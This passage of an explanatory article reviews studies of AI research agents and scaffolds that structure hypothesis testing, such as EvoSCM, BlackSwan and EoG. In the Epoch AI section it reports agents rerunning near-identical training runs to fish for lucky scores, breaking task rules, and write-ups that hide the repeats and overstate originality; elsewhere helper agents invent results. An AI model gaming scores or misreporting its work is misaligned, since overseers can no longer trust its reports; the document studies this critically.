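On the second question, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It tested them mainly on data it had artificially altered. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and spent the rest of the run on a paper defending that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

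A calculation with invented figures shows how little a weak test can establish. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment would detect a working approach 30% of the time and report a false success 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the approach works is still

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

If the experiment could detect a working approach 90% of the time, the same negative result would lower the chance to about 10%. An agent that gives negative results from weak and sensitive experiments the same weight will discard good ideas. This is also premature acceptance, here of the hypothesis that nothing works.

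In both runs, a copy of the model reviewed the agent's drafts as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the use of hand-picked examples. The agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, but it did not return to the approaches it had dropped. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model calls unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

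To check whether the scaffold was to blame, they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it also ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative result. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate only when the money was running out.

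The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have led them to present a failure as a finding. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. More important for judging the loop, they do not show that any of the rejected approaches would have worked.

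In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, an agent abandoned an approach that does work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments with negative results. Since SDPO succeeds in the original paper, the fault was more likely in the agent's implementation or tests than in the method. The agent noticed a discrepancy but seems to have attributed it to the wrong cause.

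Bisht and colleagues suggest that models are bad at knowing when to abandon a hypothesis because they learn from published papers, which seldom describe failed attempts. They cite an earlier study in which models extended known results but missed anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. The explanation is plausible but untested. It would also have to explain why Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 made the opposite error and gave up their ideas too readily.

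### Repeating an experiment until the score improves

Epoch AI's main test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding the part of the gain that came from breaking the task's rules. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had.

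Both agents reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance. If a useless method scores the same as the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs can be expected to beat the baseline's average by about 1.5 points. An agent that reports only this run appears to have found an improvement, although the best of ten baseline runs would be about as high. A best score this high therefore doesn't distinguish a working method from a useless one.

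The agents' records show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A person who read only the write-ups would have accepted conclusions that the agents' records undermine.

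Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their logs and found no case where the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a stronger claim. The agent tended to start with an attractive claim and later withdraw it. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by chance, while a conference review also rewards honest reporting of a failure. This explanation is only a possibility, because the studies used different models and only a few runs each.

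### Experiments that overturned a conclusion

The run on personas contains a clear case of an agent refuting its own claim by experiment. The agent had drafted a paper around a headline result, and its automated reviewer scored the draft 3 out of 10. The agent then ran a series of stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It also compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, so that any advantage that came only from extra training would disappear. The result overturned the headline claim, and the agent dropped it.

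In the other run, the agent avoided a false correction. It repeated its analysis on a second model for tabular data, and the new result seemed to reverse its negative conclusion. The agent then checked the statistics and found an error that invalidated the apparent reversal, though its original conclusion was still far too broad. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been instructed to check the helpers' work and caught all five.

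In these cases the agent had a particular number or claim to check, and the check settled the matter. It was much less successful at finding something better to replace what it had refuted. After the persona agent lost its headline claim, it ran a nine-hour test of a new method during an extra day that the researchers allowed. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped. David Africa, who graded that paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

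Newer models may do better at learning from failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with an earlier Epoch AI experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and other models did not improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially, over ten games. A game gives clearer feedback on how well an attempt went than an underpowered experiment does.

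## Trials of redesigned loops

Telling an agent to test its ideas properly has had mixed results, so several research groups have changed the scaffold instead. Their designs make the agent carry out a step it tends to skip, such as recording a belief, committing to a prediction or rechecking an earlier conclusion. Most trials report large gains, but a new scaffold usually changes several things at once and often uses more computation, so it can be hard to tell what caused a gain.

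### Beliefs that only evidence can change

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which the agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a prediction that could test it. The agent can then change the probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence comes from a calculation, it must first certify that the result is sound. The scaffold lets the agent declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2.

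The test questions were about which crystal structure is most stable for each compound in a family under a fixed computer model of atomic forces, and why. On one of them, an agent running GPT-5.5 gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after running tests. It refined the explanation and gave the new version 0.58, but lowered that to 0.18 after further tests, so it looked for the answer elsewhere in the crystal. The log shows which result led to each change.

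The researchers compared the protocol with an agent that planned, acted and replanned, using the same model and the same computational tools. Over three runs, the planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. With the protocol, a belief update followed the evidence 78% of the time. Much of this difference comes from the setup. An agent using the protocol updates a belief by calling a tool, and these calls are easy to count. The planning agent had no such tool, so GPT-5.5 had to look for updates in its written text and would miss any the agent didn't state. The study shows that the protocol makes beliefs visible, but it doesn't compare the quality of the two agents' answers or show that the protocol makes beliefs more accurate.

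Every hypothesis that the agent started at a probability above 0.7 ended as supported, either because these hypotheses were good or because the agent did not test them severely enough. The first explanation has some support, because hypotheses that merged earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for new ideas, and the agent had usually tested the earlier ones already. But if a probability of 0.8 is well calibrated, one in five such hypotheses should be wrong, and ten independent ones would all survive only 11% of the time. A long run without a failure would therefore mean that the starting probabilities were too low or the tests too weak. Giving the agent a false hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.85 would help to show which.

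The protocol also relies on the agent to judge its own evidence and state the new probability, so a misread result can go directly into the record. Weaker models struggled to use the protocol at all. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 ran calculations but never attached the results to a hypothesis.

### Rules and equations that can fail

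*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) leaves less to the model's judgement. Its agent stores rules of the form "under condition C, action A produces result Y". A surprising result can suggest a rule but does not count as evidence for it. Before the agent can reuse a rule in later tasks, ordinary code checks that the rule has held for at least two different sets of objects in at least two tasks. Counterexamples can narrow the rule or remove it.

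One household task in ALFWorld was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. A comparison agent with no learned rules tried to cool the mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge, and was still failing at the 50-decision limit. EvoBelief had learned from trying to cool bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge, and it finished in ten decisions.

Researchers tested the EvoBelief agent in a grid game where a correct belief becomes wrong. Only one of three keys opens a locked door, and after 20 episodes the working key changes without notice. In one run, EvoBelief relied on a rule about the blue key until episode 20. The rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, so the agent withdrew it and experimented, and in episode 26 it established that the green key now worked. In the main test, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, EvoBelief succeeded in 70.0% of episodes before the change and 88.3%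 after it. The comparison agent succeeded in only 0.4% of all episodes, but the researchers had built these versions of the game around steps that the model does not expect. In an easier version, the comparison agent succeeded about half the time and EvoBelief succeeded 81% of the time.

Without its own experiments, the agent's success rate in this game fell from 69.6% to 0.4%. Removing the requirement for independent support lowered it only to 68.3%, probably because the game always responds in the same way to the same action, so a single observation is reliable.

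An early version of EvoBelief discarded a correct rule in a simulated greenhouse task because nothing grew in a patch of soil. Growth also requires a seed, and the agent could not see whether the soil contained one. This mistake was one reason it completed none of six trials, although it had found the hidden rule about soil nutrients in all the easier ones.

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores whole explanations instead of separate rules. Each explanation is a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which quantities affect which others, and how. The agent keeps six rival models. In each round it chooses an experiment on which their predictions differ most, records the predictions, runs the experiment and revises the models whose predictions failed. A revised model must also account for all the earlier results.

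In one simulated world, the agent first hypothesized a force that weakens in proportion to distance. This hypothesis overestimated the force at middle distances, so the agent added a factor that makes the force fade faster. A later revision removed the remaining errors at short range, and the equations then matched the hidden law.

EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate from 7.3% to 56.4% across 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, while using fewer experiments. The table shows how the score for explaining the hidden law changed when Zhao and colleagues altered one part of the method at a time.

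| Version, with GPT-5.5 | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.1% |
| Free rewriting of the equations instead of targeted revisions | 70.7% |
| One causal model, with no rivals | 63.3% |
| Original agent, without EvoSCM | 51.6% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text instead of equations | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

With random experiments, hypotheses written as equations did no better than the original agent's ordinary reasoning, so choosing tests that can tell hypotheses apart seems to matter as much as their format.

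EvoBelief suits a world where an agent can learn rules one at a time and some of them later change. EvoSCM suits a system of interacting quantities where experiments return numbers. The slow shop has features of both settings, but its readings are noisy and an engineer would allow few experiments on the live service. All trials of both systems took place in simulations.

### Committing to doubts before looking

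Both systems record predictions before they receive the evidence. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single actions. Its method, BlackSwan, lets an agent read freely but checks every action that would change something.

In their example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. Suppose the agent finds a bill for $120 and an invitation naming four guests besides the user, and writes code to request $24 from each guest. BlackSwan holds the code back and takes the agent through three steps:

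1. The agent states what the action should achieve, such as an equal share for everybody who was at the dinner.
2. It lists specific ways in which this could be wrong and links each to a part of the code. One doubt is that somebody on the guest list did not come.
3. It looks for evidence on each doubt, using only actions that change nothing. It reads the user's messages and finds that one guest cancelled.

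One confirmed doubt is enough to stop the action. The agent then writes new code that requests $30 from each of the three guests who came. If the agent had looked only for supporting evidence, it would have compared the amount with the bill and the names with the invitation, and both would have matched.

BlackSwan requires the agent to give a verdict on every doubt, so the agent cannot ignore one. The action still goes ahead if no available evidence can settle a doubt, or after three rejected redrafts, so BlackSwan reduces the risk of a wrong action but does not eliminate it.

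On the 417 harder tasks in AppWorld, the simulated collection of apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% with ReAct and 84.7% with BlackSwan. To find out why, Oh and colleagues varied two features separately, this time without the model's extended reasoning:

| What the agent asks | Doubts or conditions written down before testing | Doubts or conditions formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
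| What must be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for refutation added almost nothing when the agent formed its doubts during testing, but added 5.6 points when it had written them down first. Telling an agent to seek contrary evidence may therefore do little unless it first writes down specific doubts. Even the weakest version in the table scored far above ReAct, which completed 48.0% of tasks without extended reasoning, so about three quarters of the gain over ReAct came from something other than combining refutation with written doubts. Much of it may come from checking actions in any way at all, or from other parts of the system, such as a rule that the agent must read an app's documentation before using it.

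BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and some of these were probably correct. The earlier calculation of false rejection suggests that a needless rejection mainly wastes time if the replacement is no worse, but the delays add up. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as ReAct and completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks.

The separation of doubts from testing comes from earlier work by Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues (2025), whose system POPPER tests a hypothesis through a series of attempts at falsification. A series of tests has a statistical danger. If an agent tests a false claim ten times and stops at the first result with a p-value below 0.05, it will find one about 40% of the time. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.)

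POPPER controls this risk by combining the tests in a way that allows for stopping early. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages no more than 1 when there is no real effect. One valid conversion is

e = 1 / (2√p).

The agent multiplies the e-values together as it runs the tests. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many tests the agent runs. To limit the risk of a false positive to 5%, the product must reach 20. Two results with p = 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25, which is enough. A result with p = 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, so unsuccessful tests count against the claim. This rule would stop a research agent from presenting the luckiest of many repeated runs as a discovery, as long as the product includes every run.

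The guarantee applies only if each test is valid on its own, so it does not cover a faulty experiment or a test of something that does not follow from the hypothesis. It also limits only false positives, so an agent can still reject a correct hypothesis after a weak test.

### Revisions that spread to other conclusions

When an agent revises one conclusion, others may have to change too. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), Jha, Arora and colleagues address this with EoG, a scaffold for diagnosing faults in online services. Ordinary software keeps a map of which components depend on which, and shows the model one component at a time, with its logs and any conclusions about its neighbours. The model labels the component as the origin of the fault, a symptom, healthy or undecided. When a label changes, the software has the model re-examine the neighbouring components. If a label keeps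 alternating, the software sets it to undecided.

Their example closely resembles the slow shop. A website's front end calls a gateway, which calls a processor, which calls a database. During a flash sale, the database runs out of memory and customers see errors. The model traces the errors from the gateway to the database and labels the database the origin. It looks again, sees that traffic from the processor is 30% above normal, and relabels the database a symptom. It then re-examines the processor and the gateway and finds that the extra traffic began at the front end, with the sale. An agent that had stopped at the database would have restarted it, and the memory would have filled up again.

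Jha and colleagues tested EoG on 35 faults from ITBench, a benchmark of problems in running computer systems. The table shows how much of the true cause each agent identified in at least two of its three runs.

| Model | ReAct | EoG without spreading revisions | Full EoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
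| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 85.7% | 94.3% |

For these models, spreading revisions added 6 to 14 points. The rest of the gain came from having software decide which component to examine next and keep track of the results. When the researchers instead described the whole procedure in a prompt and left the ReAct agent to follow it, GPT-5.1 scored 2.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 scored zero. Gemini 3 Flash had scored 74.3% without those instructions. The models seem to have been unable to manage the procedure and diagnose the fault at the same time.

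The ReAct agents often failed because they never looked at the faulty component or never fetched the evidence about it. They seldom ignored evidence they had. Ríos-García and colleagues found unused evidence in 68% of traces, but they studied research agents, which usually run their own experiments and so already have the results. In a large online service, by contrast, a fault is hard to find among millions of records.

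With GPT-5.1, EoG used more than twice as much input text as ReAct, but with Gemini 3 Flash it used about a third less. These counts exclude the models' reasoning. EoG also had advantages that may be hard to reproduce elsewhere, including a map of the system and tools designed to select the relevant records for each component. Some of the researchers who developed EoG had also built the benchmark.

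### Choosing the remedy for a type of failure

A scaffold can also control what happens after a failure. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, argue that adding more instructions or examples after every failure can make matters worse, because the material may have nothing to do with the problem. Their system, DARC, first examines failures on practice tasks to find the main weakness in each type of work. For household tasks it was impossible actions, for AppWorld missing knowledge of procedures, and for financial data answers in the wrong format. DARC then considers only remedies that suit the weakness, and chooses an order in which to try them by maximising

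success rate − λ × max(0, average cost − free allowance),

where λ sets how heavily extra cost counts. Wang and colleagues report better average results than agents with a general set of remedies, with fewer steps or fewer retrieved examples.

DARC diagnoses each type of task in advance, not each individual failure, so it would give every slow web service the same sequence of remedies, whether the cause was a missing index or too many retries. It also moves to the next remedy only when the benchmark's own checker reports that the last attempt failed. The experiments with repeated guesses showed that such a checker is valuable in itself. In ALFWorld, diagnosis reduced the number of combinations to consider, but a version that chose from all the remedies without diagnosis was just as accurate.

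### Retries, baselines and stronger models

A fresh attempt can account for much of the gain from feedback, so a redesigned loop should have to beat repeated attempts that use the same amount of compute. None of the main comparisons above tests this directly, but two of the studies contain enough data for an approximate test. With GPT-5.5, the original agent in the physics trial solved 27.3% of the worlds in at least one of five attempts. EvoSCM solved 56.4% in a single attempt, so giving the original agent five attempts would not have closed the gap, even if the best one were always chosen.

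The results for EoG depend on the model. With GPT-5.1, ReAct identified 22.9% of the causes in at least one of three runs, while EoG identified 88.6% in a majority of runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, ReAct identified 94.3% in at least one run, and EoG identified the same share in a majority of runs. EoG's advantage with Gemini 3 Flash is therefore consistency, which is still useful because an engineer who receives three different diagnoses has no safe way to tell which is right.

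BlackSwan has no comparison of this kind. It scored 81.5% without extended reasoning, well above ReAct's 58.4% with it, so extended reasoning alone was not enough for ReAct to match it. Retries are also harder to arrange in AppWorld, where a mistaken payment may be irreversible.

A comparison agent's score can depend heavily on its setup. In the EvoBelief trials, ReAct solved between 34% and 50% of ALFWorld tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Oh and colleagues report 98.8% for ReAct on the same benchmark with Qwen3.5-27B, which is probably not a much stronger model. Their agent had two worked examples and could reason at length, while the agent in the EvoBelief trials had to reply with a short action. Some of EvoBelief's gain on ALFWorld may therefore come from rules that a better prompt would have made unnecessary. Oh and colleagues also had to rebuild their main competitor, ACCORD,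 because its code was not public. With extended reasoning, ACCORD's score on the harder AppWorld tasks rose from 63.5% with one worked example to 71.9% with three.

Most of these trials had an independent check of success, such as AppWorld's tests, ITBench's known causes or the prediction errors in the physics worlds, but the trial of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol had none. Except in the game with the changing key, the main scores count both correct first guesses and wrong ones that the agent later corrected, so they do not measure how much each design raises the correction rate.

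The gains tend to be smaller where the model already does well, since there is less room for improvement. BlackSwan added 20.9 points for MiniMax M2.7 but only 6.0 for GLM-5.3-Flash, which already completed 77.5% of the tasks with ReAct. In household and laboratory simulations using GPT-5.4, EvoBelief clearly beat WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also learns from failed predictions, in only one of four comparisons. Its leads of 4 to 6 points in the other three could have been due to chance. EvoSCM is an exception, since its explanation score rose by about 25 points with GPT-5.4 and 23 with the stronger GPT-5.5. None of these trials used the strongest models of late 2026, which may carry out some of the missing steps without being forced to.

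### How scaffolds can matter both little and a lot

These results seem to contradict those of Ríos-García and colleagues, who attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in research agents' success to the scaffold. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* cites that study to support the view that a scaffold cannot replace a capable model. In coding, however, telling GLM 5.3 to test applications in a browser raised its success rate from 31.5% to 43.5%.

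A share of variation depends on how different the compared scaffolds and models are. Suppose a weak model scores 30% and a strong one 70%, and a better scaffold adds five points to each. The scaffold then accounts for

5² / (5² + 40²) ≈ 1.5%

of the variation in the four scores. If the two models were only ten points apart, the same scaffold would account for 20%. If the scaffold added 30 points and the models were 40 apart, it would account for 36%.

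Ríos-García and colleagues compared two very similar scaffolds, so a small average effect is unsurprising. EoG and ReAct differ far more. In the same kind of calculation on the eight ReAct and full EoG scores in the table above, the scaffold accounts for about 71% of the variation and the model for 17%. The best and worst models were 69 points apart under ReAct but only 6 under EoG. Neither percentage applies to scaffolds in general.

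How much a redesign helps also depends on the task. In ITBench, the agents struggled mainly to examine a large system in an orderly way, which ordinary software can do reliably. In the browser tests, one instruction got the agents to use a tool they had mostly ignored. But to identify an unknown substance from a few chemical tests, the model must draw the right inference from each result, and changing the format of tool calls cannot give it that ability.

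EvoSCM suggests that a scaffold can help even with inference, since its physics worlds are also research tasks in which the agent has to discover something hidden. The scaffold turns part of the reasoning into equations that make exact predictions, so an error appears as a difference between the predicted and observed values. The agents that investigated personas and data drift for Kirgis and colleagues had no such equations. They had to decide whether an idea had failed or the experiment had been too small to tell, and none of these scaffolds has been shown to improve that judgement.
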